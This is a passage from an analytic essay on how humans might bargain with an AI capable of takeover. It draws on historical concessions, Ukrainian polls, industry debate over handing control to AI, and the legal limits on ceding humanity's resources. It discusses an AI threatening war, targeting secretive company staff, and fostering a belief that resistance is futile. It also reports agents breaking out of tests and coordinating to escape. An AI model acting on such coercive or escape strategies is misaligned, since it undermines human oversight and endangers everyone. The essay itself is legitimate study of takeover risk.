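On those figures alone, Finland should have accepted the first offer, but the figures leave out the risk that the Soviet Union would later take more. In June 1940 it accused the Baltic states of breaking their treaties and sent in more troops. With Soviet forces already based in their countries, the three governments gave way, and by August Stalin had annexed all three countries. The Soviets deported the presidents of Estonia and Latvia, who both died in custody.

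Whether refusing saved Finland depends on what Stalin would have done if it had accepted his demands. Sechser describes the demands as a way to protect Leningrad from a German attack, which suggests that a deal might have held. Keyes, in *Stalin's Finland Fiasco*, studies the puppet government that Stalin set up under the Finnish communist O. W. Kuusinen when the war began, and concludes that conquest would have made Finland a puppet state or even a Soviet republic. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* describes two failed attempts by Stalin to destroy the Finnish state during the Second World War. But Stalin may have widened his aims only after Finland refused, so neither account shows what he wanted in October.

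Four countries are also too few to show that refusal works. Finland's forests, lakes and harsh winter helped its defenders, and Stalin had reasons to stop early, including the risk that Britain and France would intervene. Finland then joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and lost again in 1944. It kept its parliament and market economy, but deferred to Moscow in foreign policy for decades. History Today's review of Kimmo Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* counts a third escape in the late 1940s, when plans for a communist coup came to nothing.

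Independence can be partial, as it was for Finland. Finns governed themselves at home but accepted limits on their foreign policy. Humans would be in roughly the same position if they kept the Earth under a treaty that barred them from the stars. The Finns got those terms after showing Stalin, who had expected an easy win, how hard it would be to take the rest of their country. Humans would gain as much by fighting only if an AI had similarly underestimated them, and an AI would probably judge its chances better than Stalin did.

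### Japan in 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the Americans froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil. Their terms for restoring trade later included Japanese withdrawal from Indochina and China.

Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a war with the United States. In the summer of 1941, young officials at a government institute simulated one and concluded that Japan would lose. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told the prime minister that he could run wild for the first six months or a year but had no confidence in what came after. The army minister, Tojo Hideki, said that a man sometimes has to jump with his eyes closed from the terrace of Kiyomizu, a hillside temple in Kyoto.

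Japan had several of the reasons for refusal at once. The navy's oil would run out within about two years, so waiting would only weaken Japan. Tojo thought that leaving China would waste the lives already lost there and endanger Japan's hold on Korea and Manchuria. Politicians who favored restraint had reason to fear for their lives, since naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and army officers had attempted a coup in 1936. Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, compared the country to a patient whose only hope was a dangerous operation. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects made the same kind of choice when they gambled to avoid a certain loss.

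Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of Southeast Asia, fortify the Pacific and hold on until Germany had won in Europe and the Americans had lost interest. They were betting on a limited war, without expecting to conquer the United States, although their own experts expected a long one.

About three million Japanese people died, and the Allies occupied the country until 1952. The terms Japan had rejected would have let it keep its home islands, army, emperor and probably Korea. Japan's refusal is the strongest evidence among these cases that capable people with good information about the odds can reject an offer far above the minimum the bargaining formula gives them. But Japan's leaders didn't believe they were choosing extinction, which is the result the most pessimistic researchers expect from a lost war with an AI.

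### How Ukrainians' minimum has moved

Leaders made the decisions in all these cases, and nobody polled the Melians or the Finns. Polls in Ukraine provide a rare record of what the public says it would concede during a war. Since May 2022, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked Ukrainians to choose between two statements, given in its *Readiness of the Ukrainian population for territorial concessions*. One is that Ukraine may give up some territory to reach peace as quickly as possible and keep its independence. The other is that it should not give up any, even if this prolongs the war and threatens its independence.

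In July 2022, 84 percent of Ukrainians ruled out any territorial concession (Roshchina 2022, *Territorial concessions are unacceptable to 84% of Ukrainians*). By the early summer of 2025 the figure was 52 percent (Ukrinform, *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions*), and it has hardly changed since. In a survey at the end of 2025, KIIS also asked about particular kinds of concession, and the answers varied widely (Pohorilov 2026, *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line*).

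In 2026 KIIS asked about a more concrete offer, in which Ukraine would withdraw from the parts of the eastern Donbas region it still holds in exchange for American and European security guarantees. Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026) reports the result from the start of the year. Grushetskyi's *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (2026) covers the latest survey, from November 21 to December 2, which included an experiment in which each person heard one of three randomly chosen versions of the offer.

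| What Ukraine would concede | Date of survey | Would accept | Reject outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some territory, unspecified | July 2022 | 10% | 84% |
| Some territory, unspecified | May–June 2025 | 38% | 52% |
| Some territory, unspecified | Nov–Dec 2025 | 33% | 53% |
| A frozen front line, with no recognition of Russia's gains | Nov–Dec 2025 | 39% | 50% |
| Official recognition of some territory as Russian | Nov–Dec 2025 | 25% | 58% |
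| Land that Ukraine still controls | Nov–Dec 2025 | 18% | 66% |
| The rest of Donbas, for unspecified guarantees | January 2026 | 40% | 52% |
| The rest of Donbas, for unspecified guarantees | Nov–Dec 2026 | 33% | 61% |
| The rest of Donbas, for limited US guarantees that come only afterwards | Nov–Dec 2026 | 19% | 75% |
| The rest of Donbas, after Western troops deploy to defend Ukraine | Nov–Dec 2026 | 42% | 51% |

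The last two rows are the most relevant to a deal with an AI. Ukraine would give up the same land in both, but outright refusal drops by 24 percentage points when the protection is stronger and comes first. Each version was heard by 320 to 355 people, so each figure has a margin of error of 7 points, but the gap is too wide to be chance. This supports the earlier calculation, in which people who distrust a promise need better terms to make up for the risk. A treaty with an AI might win far more support if humans received a concrete safeguard, such as working control over its chips, before they gave anything up.

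Half of the respondents still rejected the offer outright even if Western troops would arrive first. Some may have doubted that those troops would really fight. Others may hold the land sacred, in the sense of the West Bank experiments, or object to abandoning the people who live there. The area is a small part of Ukraine, but it includes the heavily defended cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, so losing it would make another invasion easier. The percentage of land alone is therefore a poor guide to how Ukrainians see the offer.

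Poll answers also depend on how the question is worded. According to The Moscow Times' *Половина украинцев заявила социологам о готовности уступить территории ради мира* (2026), 51.7 percent of Ukrainians polled by Active Group would allow a territorial compromise to end the war. bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* describes a KIIS poll in which a majority supported a deal once the question stressed its benefits.

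People can also want a war to end without accepting the enemy's terms. Russia Matters' *Polls Show Ukrainians Increasingly Want End to War* reports Gallup polls in which the share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 percent in 2022 to 24 percent in 2025, while support for negotiating as soon as possible rose from 22 to 69 percent. Gallup (2026) found little further change this year. Yet in the summer of 2025, only 17 percent of Ukrainians would accept a peace plan on Russian terms, and 76 percent were categorically against it.

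Pressure doesn't reliably make people less willing to keep fighting. In October 2026, after the United States had eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave Ukraine, 62 percent of Ukrainians surveyed said they would endure the war for as long as necessary, up from earlier in the year (Mukhina, 2026, *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*). By early December the figure had fallen to 55 percent. Grushetskyi links the drop to Russian attacks on civilians and the onset of winter, and notes that most of the people who no longer gave this answer had become unsure. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) argues that fear of occupation keeps people willing to go on. It also reports that 77 percent believed Ukraine could continue to defend itself effectively.

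Because of that confidence, Ukraine is limited evidence about how humans would act in a war they expected to lose. The 84 percent who refused any concession in July 2022 had just seen their army drive the Russians back from Kyiv. KIIS also can't reach people in occupied territory or those who fled abroad, and some respondents may be reluctant to admit during a war that they would give way. Even so, the polls show that the minimum a public will accept can change. About a third of Ukrainians moved away from absolute refusal in three years, as they learned how long and deadly the war would be.

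### What defeat by an AI would change

Most of the defeated peoples in these cases eventually recovered something. The Spartan general Lysander brought the surviving Melians home in 405 BC, Japan had one of the largest economies in the world by the late 1960s, and the Baltic states regained their independence in 1991. A nation that expects to recover from defeat has less reason to accept bad terms. For the same reason, expecting mercy from a victorious AI would raise the lowest offer worth accepting. People who believed that the AI would kill everyone would have more reason to give in than any of these governments had.

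But conceding wouldn't be temporary either. The Baltic governments gave in to the Soviet Union, and their countries regained independence because it collapsed half a century later. A dominant AI might never collapse, so humans who accepted harsh terms couldn't count on escaping them later. Because defeat and surrender would both be permanent, a wrong choice would be worse, but permanence alone isn't a reason to prefer fighting or conceding.

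Other states can also distract a weaker state's enemy or send the weaker state aid. Stalin had to worry about Britain, France and Germany while he fought Finland, and Ukraine has had Western weapons and money. Humanity has no outside power to call on. The nearest substitute would be another AI, which might want a similar share of resources for itself.

A human victor usually needs something from the people it defeats. Athens wanted tribute from Melos before deciding to destroy it, and an empire gets little from a province without farmers or workers. The conquered therefore keep some influence, because they can work slowly, hide food or make the country ungovernable. An AI that needed neither human labor nor a habitable planet could ignore that resistance.

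On balance, these differences suggest that people would be less willing to fight an AI they expected to kill them than the historical record implies. The differences matter less for people who expected to survive a defeat or thought the AI was bluffing, and weaker states have often fought because of such doubts.

The speed of the war could matter as much as the odds of winning. Finland stopped fighting after three and a half months because by then both sides knew what more fighting would involve, and it kept most of its territory. Ukrainians have had years to reconsider what they would concede. If an AI could win within days, people who had refused its terms out of anger or misplaced confidence would have no time to change their minds.

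## What developers and governments say they would do

If an AI could win a war within days, its demands would go to whoever was already dealing with it, probably a company's staff and a few officials. Hardly anyone in either group has said publicly what terms they would accept. The closest thing to a direct forecast comes from an online debate between two people about whether deals could prevent an AI takeover.

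One of them thought that if humans could avoid a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large percentage of all future resources, there was a less than 50 percent chance that humans would do so. This estimate mostly reflected doubts about human competence, since the same person doubted that humans would use many of the other ways to reduce the danger. The other replied that a few people could make an adequate offer without the agreement of humanity as a whole, and that the offer could be small if the AI had diminishing returns to resources.

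An AI with modest goals might be satisfied with a large bitcoin wallet, but they agreed that a large fraction of the stars would be much harder to promise credibly. A few individuals can't easily give an AI lasting legal rights or weapons to punish humans for cheating, so a deal that large would probably need a government's support.

These are two people's guesses about humans making an offer. An AI capable of takeover could instead dictate terms that humans would only have to accept. Governments that had never designed a treaty might still sign one under threat. The estimate is therefore better evidence of whether humans would miss the chance of an early deal than of whether they would reject a late one.

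### Handing control to an AI that people trust

Developers have said much more about a willing handover to a trusted AI. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people in the industry hold this view because they see the outcome as inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that it gave his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's.

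The blogger Scott Alexander defends handover in his essay *Against Against Handover*. He describes five versions, including President Claude and Night Watchman, and Parekh (2026) lists them in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favoring the last version, called God, in which people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then rather let the AI choose a direction for itself and humanity than have people steer it, and he suggests simply prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

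Other supporters argue by analogy with narrower decisions. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, they say, people should drive far less. Likewise, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical for people to insist on staying in charge.

Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such an AI, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the AI companies have no real alternative. He thinks every other plan he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is worse or too unstable to last.

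The dispute became much more public on November 25, when the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), which described views inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February, for example, he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

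Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

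Rival executives had already publicly supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using such phrases for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. His rivals did have commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

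Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published it, so it is probably just an impression.

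Alexander's proposal applies only after people have satisfied themselves that the AI is fully aligned, so even an accurate count of its supporters wouldn't measure how many would concede to a misaligned AI.

An anonymous employee of a large AI company came closer to accepting a settlement. He told Teslo that rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. He ranked permanent disempowerment above extinction, a comparison that polls have left out. If he also thought humans had almost no chance of winning a war, then under the bargaining formula he should accept very poor terms.

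Ball's explanation of the consensus also suggests that people might be less willing to give way if they saw good evidence that humans could stay in charge. People who believe AI control is inevitable put humanity's chance of keeping control near zero, and the lower that chance, the less they should insist on in a deal. An AI that wanted to concede little would have reason to encourage that belief, just as the Athenian envoys told the Melians that resistance was hopeless.

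A few people in the industry might not try to negotiate at all. Teslo describes "successionists", who would accept human extinction if something better replaced humanity, and says they seem to be uncommon. Successionists would already consider a universe full of capable machines a success, so they would accept almost any offer, however little it gave humans.

### Preferring never to build superintelligence

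On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would prefer never to build superintelligence if it meant giving up human control of the future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment.

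*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposed limits, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, and using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

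A person can sincerely make this vow and still concede later. The woman in the earlier polling example preferred today's world to life under a ruling AI, so she could sign OpenAI's statement. But she should accept an AI's rule if somebody built superintelligence anyway and it was very likely to win a war, because never building it would no longer be an option.

Amodei went further in one respect when he told Axios that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Taken literally, this makes self-rule a sacred value, one that shouldn't be given up even to stay alive. But he was comparing AI rule with autocracy, and probably wasn't considering an AI that could kill everyone. In another interview this year, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. So he would consider giving machines more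 power if the threat were serious enough, at least while humans still decided whether to go to war.

The companies have followed their statements with some actions that slowed their own work. In September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are evidence that companies will give up some time and money to keep control, but much weaker evidence that the same people would risk everyone's lives to keep it.

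Humans could also lose control without ever deciding to concede it. Altman has said that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organizations that work with AI tend to give it more and more of themselves because doing so has brought them success. These gradual handovers resemble the small territorial concessions in Fearon's model, none of which is worth a war. Even a company that had vowed never to surrender control might not notice when it had to choose.

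### What governments have promised

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a similar vow on the same day as OpenAI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his call for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants international agreement on four points:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
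- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November.

In July, Chinese President Xi Jinping stressed that AI must always be under human control and urged countries not to put one nation's security above that of others, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Earlier commitments were narrower. In November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk AI systems.

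US President Donald Trump has rejected international guardrails. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump was arguing for leaving the matter to one person, not for AI control. That person's reservation point, the worst deal they would accept, could then become everyone's.

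The leaders of Britain and China both want humans in control, but their statements don't specify which humans. Each government might keep building a powerful AI because it would rather control the AI itself than have a rival control it. The statements also depend on people still being able to step in. They are policies for preventing an AI from being able to dictate terms, and none of them covers what to do if prevention fails.

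These promises are also about control, and hardly mention resources. Burnham's principle would rule out a treaty that left humans the Earth and gave an independent AI every star but the Sun, because humans would no longer control the AI. OpenAI's narrower wording might allow it, because people who governed themselves on Earth could say they had kept control over their own future. A developer or government could therefore concede most future resources and claim to have kept its word.

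Leaders have broken clearer promises than these under pressure. In June 1985, with American hostages in Lebanon, President Ronald Reagan said that the United States would never make concessions to terrorists. Within a year his administration was selling missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing a few hostages. The public found out only when a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales in November 1986. Leaders would probably face more pressure to make concessions if an AI threatened billions of people.

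A public vow may still affect what a leader does, because breaking it openly is humiliating. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". A president who had won office on that message would find it very hard to announce a treaty with an AI. He might fight when he would otherwise have conceded, or concede in secret.

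### Who would receive the demand

Company employees have already had to make quick decisions about an AI that was out of their control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit duties, describes over 17,000 actions in one weekend.

OpenAI employees decided whether and how to supervise the model, what to do when they found agents coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume training. The company's nonprofit must answer for these decisions afterwards, under commitments that state attorneys general had secured. No one was bargaining with the agents, but the incident shows that a developer's employees would probably be the first to hear from an AI that wanted to bargain.

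Governments move more slowly. Burnham telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before speaking to Parliament, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. That is quick for a government, but the international agreement he wants is almost a year away. If an AI gave humans 48 hours to answer, its developer's executives might reach a head of government, but there would be no time for a parliamentary debate or a referendum.

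Some AI safety plans would also keep the most dangerous systems secret for as long as possible. Alexander favors leaving room for what he calls "plan C", in which careful companies race to build very dangerous AI before anyone else, then spend their lead making it safer. They release it only when a less careful company is about to catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that this amounts to a plan for the "good guys" to dominate everyone else. He believes AI thinkers in the San Francisco area have come to favor small coalitions over large ones.

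Plan C could also give a misaligned AI months when it could make an offer only to the staff of one company. The staff might have good reasons not to tell anyone else. Publicity could cause panic, prompt a rival state to attack, or lead their own government to seize the company, so even those who wanted to resist might prefer to do so quietly.

During the Cuban missile crisis, a few American officials secretly made a concession on the public's behalf that may have prevented a nuclear war. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would take its missiles out of Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba and said nothing about the trade. Only a few members of the committee advising Kennedy on the crisis knew about the deal, and officials denied it for years.

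A promise about distant galaxies might be even easier to hide than one about missiles in Turkey, since nobody would miss the galaxies for thousands of years. An AI that ran the army would be much harder to hide, and AI companies are not good at keeping secrets. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios in November about whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models were safe to release. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, wants governments to receive reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated. Such reports would help officials notice that an AI was becoming hard to control, before it made any demands.

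### Why their minimums would differ

A war that ended in extinction would kill company staff, cabinet members and the public alike, but they would lose different things by conceding. A company with 5,000 employees has less than a millionth of the world's population, so its staff would bear a tiny part of humanity's loss of future resources. Yet they could keep all of any reward the AI gave them for agreeing, such as safety or a fortune.

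Competition pushes a company the same way. If it shuts down its best model, it alone falls behind, while the whole world shares the benefit. Teslo says that some people in San Francisco feel unable to stop on their own and want an outside force to stop them. A company in that position might pay its AI to keep working in a situation where a government would switch it off.

Cabinet members have more to lose by accepting an AI's offer. They may have publicly promised to keep humans in control, and voters can remove them for breaking that promise. Rulers have even more reason to refuse if their enemies might jail or kill them after a surrender, as the previous section described. Members of the public have no office to protect, but they are usually the last to hear about an offer.

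The bargaining formula can include these private stakes. Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, defeat means extinction, and the war would do no other damage. If the whole future is worth 1, fighting is worth 0.10 to humans, so that is the least they should accept in a deal. Now suppose, with invented figures, that conceding brings the company's leaders a private gain worth 0.04, while the cabinet loses 0.05 in careers and reputation. The leaders would then accept a deal that leaves humans 0.06, and the cabinet would hold out for 0.15.

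| Who decides | Value the share itself must have | Minimum if all resources count equally | Minimum on the steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders | 0.06 | 6% | 1 part in 16 million |
| The public | 0.10 | 10% | 1 part in 9 million |
| The cabinet | 0.15 | 15% | 1 part in 6 million |

If everyone values all resources equally and the AI will concede up to 12 percent, it can reach a deal with the public or the company but not with the cabinet. The company would accept 7 percent, while the public would insist on more than 10. If the AI could choose whom to approach, it would therefore have reason to choose the company and ask its leaders to keep the offer secret. On the steep curve, all three would gladly accept 12 percent, so who decided would matter much less.

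Companies and governments would also have different information. A company that had tested its own model might put the AI's chance of winning at 90 percent, while a cabinet that had seen only a summary might put it at 70 percent. If the cabinet valued all resources equally, the lower estimate alone would raise the minimum share it would accept from 10 to 30 percent, a much bigger change than lost careers would cause. Some governments are better placed than others to check what a company tells them. ABC News reports that the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

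The company might be wrong too. Its engineers could have believed a model's false claims about its abilities, or its leaders could exaggerate the danger to excuse a deal they had already made. A government that refused to believe the company would sometimes prevent a surrender to a weak AI, but if the AI was strong, the refusal would sometimes start a war.

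## Who has the authority to give away humanity's future

The company staff or cabinet members who first heard an AI's demand might have the power to accept it, but they might not have legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision that binds others. For example, an engineer who could copy a dangerous model onto the open internet has power over everyone's future but no right to decide it.

Under the legal rule *nemo dat quod non habet*, "nobody gives what they don't have". If three siblings inherit a house, for example, one of them can generally sell her own third without asking the other two, but she can't sell theirs. By that rule, no one could sign away more than a very small part of the future.

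### What a company, a state or the United Nations could give

An AI company can pledge its own money, chips and model weights, as in Redwood Research's plan to pay CoCo-Q through a foundation, but not other people's land or taxes. If its executives signed a deal giving an AI 95 percent of the future, they would bind only the company. They could still do great harm by carrying out their side of the deal, such as releasing the AI from its test environment, before anyone with more authority heard about it.

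Governments can give away more, but constitutions limit how they do it. Article 53 of the French constitution requires an act of parliament for any treaty that cedes territory, and no cession is valid without the consent of the populations concerned. Under Article 73 of Ukraine's constitution, only a nationwide referendum can change the country's territory, and Ukraine's 2021 referendum law barred holding one under martial law. So a Ukrainian president could not have lawfully given up the rest of Donbas during the war just by signing a deal.

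The French rule depends on which population has to consent. In December 1974 the Comoros, a group of French islands off East Africa, voted overwhelmingly for independence, but one island, Mayotte, voted to stay French. A year later France's Constitutional Council ruled that Mayotte could not leave the republic without its people's consent, and it is still French. A treaty that gave an AI everything beyond the Earth would concern the population of every country, so by the same reasoning no country could approve it for the others. But if every place like Mayotte had a veto, the treaty would almost certainly fail.

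Other stars are even harder to give away, because no state owns them. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which more than 110 states have joined, bars states from acquiring any part of space by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. States are free to explore and use space, and a government could promise an AI not to do so. It could also hold its citizens to that promise, since the treaty makes states responsible for what private parties do in space. But every other state would keep its own freedom, so an AI would need the same promise from nearly 200 governments to get a lawful monopoly on the stars.

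The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", and bars companies and individuals, as well as states, from owning any part of its surface or the resources still in the ground. It also covers the other planets and asteroids of the solar system, but not other stars. Only 17 states remained in the agreement after Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China had never joined.

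Most governments agree that no state may own a planet, but they don't agree on whether anyone may mine one. In 2015, for example, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own whatever they extract from asteroids. An AI that took Mercury apart to build solar collectors could argue that it was only mining the planet.

The members of the United Nations never gave it the power to give away humanity's future, though it may seem the natural body to speak for everyone. The General Assembly can mostly only recommend actions. Each state has one vote, so countries with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. The Security Council can issue binding orders to keep the peace, but it has only 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a decision.

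The International Seabed Authority acts for humanity as a whole. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the rights to minerals on the deep seabed belong to all mankind, and the Authority manages them on its behalf. Governments could set up a similar body for space. But the Authority can only license mining and control what happens to the minerals that miners bring up. It has no power to sell the seabed's resources outright, so it isn't a precedent for a body that could give away humanity's resources.

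### Whether an AI could lawfully receive anything

Owning property or enforcing a contract normally requires legal personhood, the status that lets people and corporations have rights and duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) finds that no court or government has recognized an AI as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never released documents to support this.

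Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance, starting with Idaho in 2022. Idaho's law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and the environment (Counsel Stack, *Idaho Statutes § 5-346*). The first draft said only "animals" and made no exception for corporations. Liebman recounts that the sponsor returned six days later with a new version, apparently having realized that humans are animals and that corporations are arguably inanimate objects.

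Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars government bodies in the state from granting or recognizing AI personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, argues that the law violates the separation of powers. Its case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would matter more to a settlement, because it would bar an AI from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, as well as from serving as a company director. Anything an AI generated or managed would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If a treaty gave an AI 95 percent of the universe, a literal reading of the bill might make that share the developer's property under Ohio law.

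The bill has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' committee record, *Technology and Innovation*, shows three hearings but no vote. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. If they don't, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill next session.

Similar proposals have had mixed results elsewhere. Tennessee's legislature passed one this spring, by 93 votes to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed another by 94 to 2, but a second tracker, Ungovr, doesn't list it as enacted. Fox News describes a Missouri bill much like Ohio's.

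| State | Latest known status | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 | Government bodies may not grant or recognize personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" in state law does not include AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023, but lawmakers removed the ban before passing it | No ban on personhood |
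| Ohio | Bill in a House committee | No personhood, property or company office |
| Missouri | Bill introduced | No personhood, property or company office |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, apparently not enacted | No personhood |

These laws would hardly affect a dominant AI, which could take what it wanted without legal title. They could do more to obstruct the small, early deals that might keep humans from facing such an AI. For example, Idaho's and Utah's laws are obstacles to the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs.

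The wording of those two laws doesn't seem to prevent a foundation run by humans from holding money for an AI's benefit. An AI might also act through a company. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the state's corporate law, since a corporation operated by AI is still a legal person. Ohio's bill would make both routes harder, because it covers control of property as well as ownership.

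The Regulatory Review criticizes the state laws and bills for having no expiry date, and suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. It also reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their AI. A legislature could prevent that by keeping owners liable for harm, while still letting trustees hold money for an AI.

### A cabinet with 48 hours to answer

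Suppose an AI gives the British cabinet 48 hours to accept a permanent deal that leaves humans 5 percent of future resources. The AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war and would kill everyone if it won. Even if a deal made under threat is binding, the cabinet would need the authority to accept it on behalf of everyone else. Theories of legitimacy differ on where that authority could come from.

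John Locke argued in 1689 that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. To get the consent of 8.3 billion people in 48 hours, the cabinet would have to ask about 48,000 of them every second. Even if 99.9 percent agreed, 8.3 million would not. Locke thought that people could also consent silently, by staying in a country and enjoying its protection. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea. The same objection applies to the treaty, because people who rejected it would have nowhere else to go.

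But the cabinet would have no more consent to refuse the deal than to accept it. A war would expose everyone to a 90 percent risk of death, including people who would gladly have taken the deal. If the decision requires actual consent, the cabinet has no right to accept or refuse.

A democratic theory is less demanding. It lets the cabinet decide for people who disagree with it because the cabinet won power under fair rules and can lose it under the same rules. But this gives the cabinet a claim to speak only for the British, about 0.8 percent of humanity. Even at home, the government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Ministers can skip this step in exceptional cases, but doing so would weaken their democratic authority.

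Such authority can be uncertain even when a government has months to establish it, as happened in Colombia. In October 2016, 50.2 percent of voters rejected the government's peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. The government renegotiated, and Congress approved a revised agreement within two months without a second referendum. In 2018, Colombians elected a president who had campaigned against the agreement. British voters could likewise remove a cabinet that had signed a treaty with an AI, but the next government would be unable to get out of the treaty.

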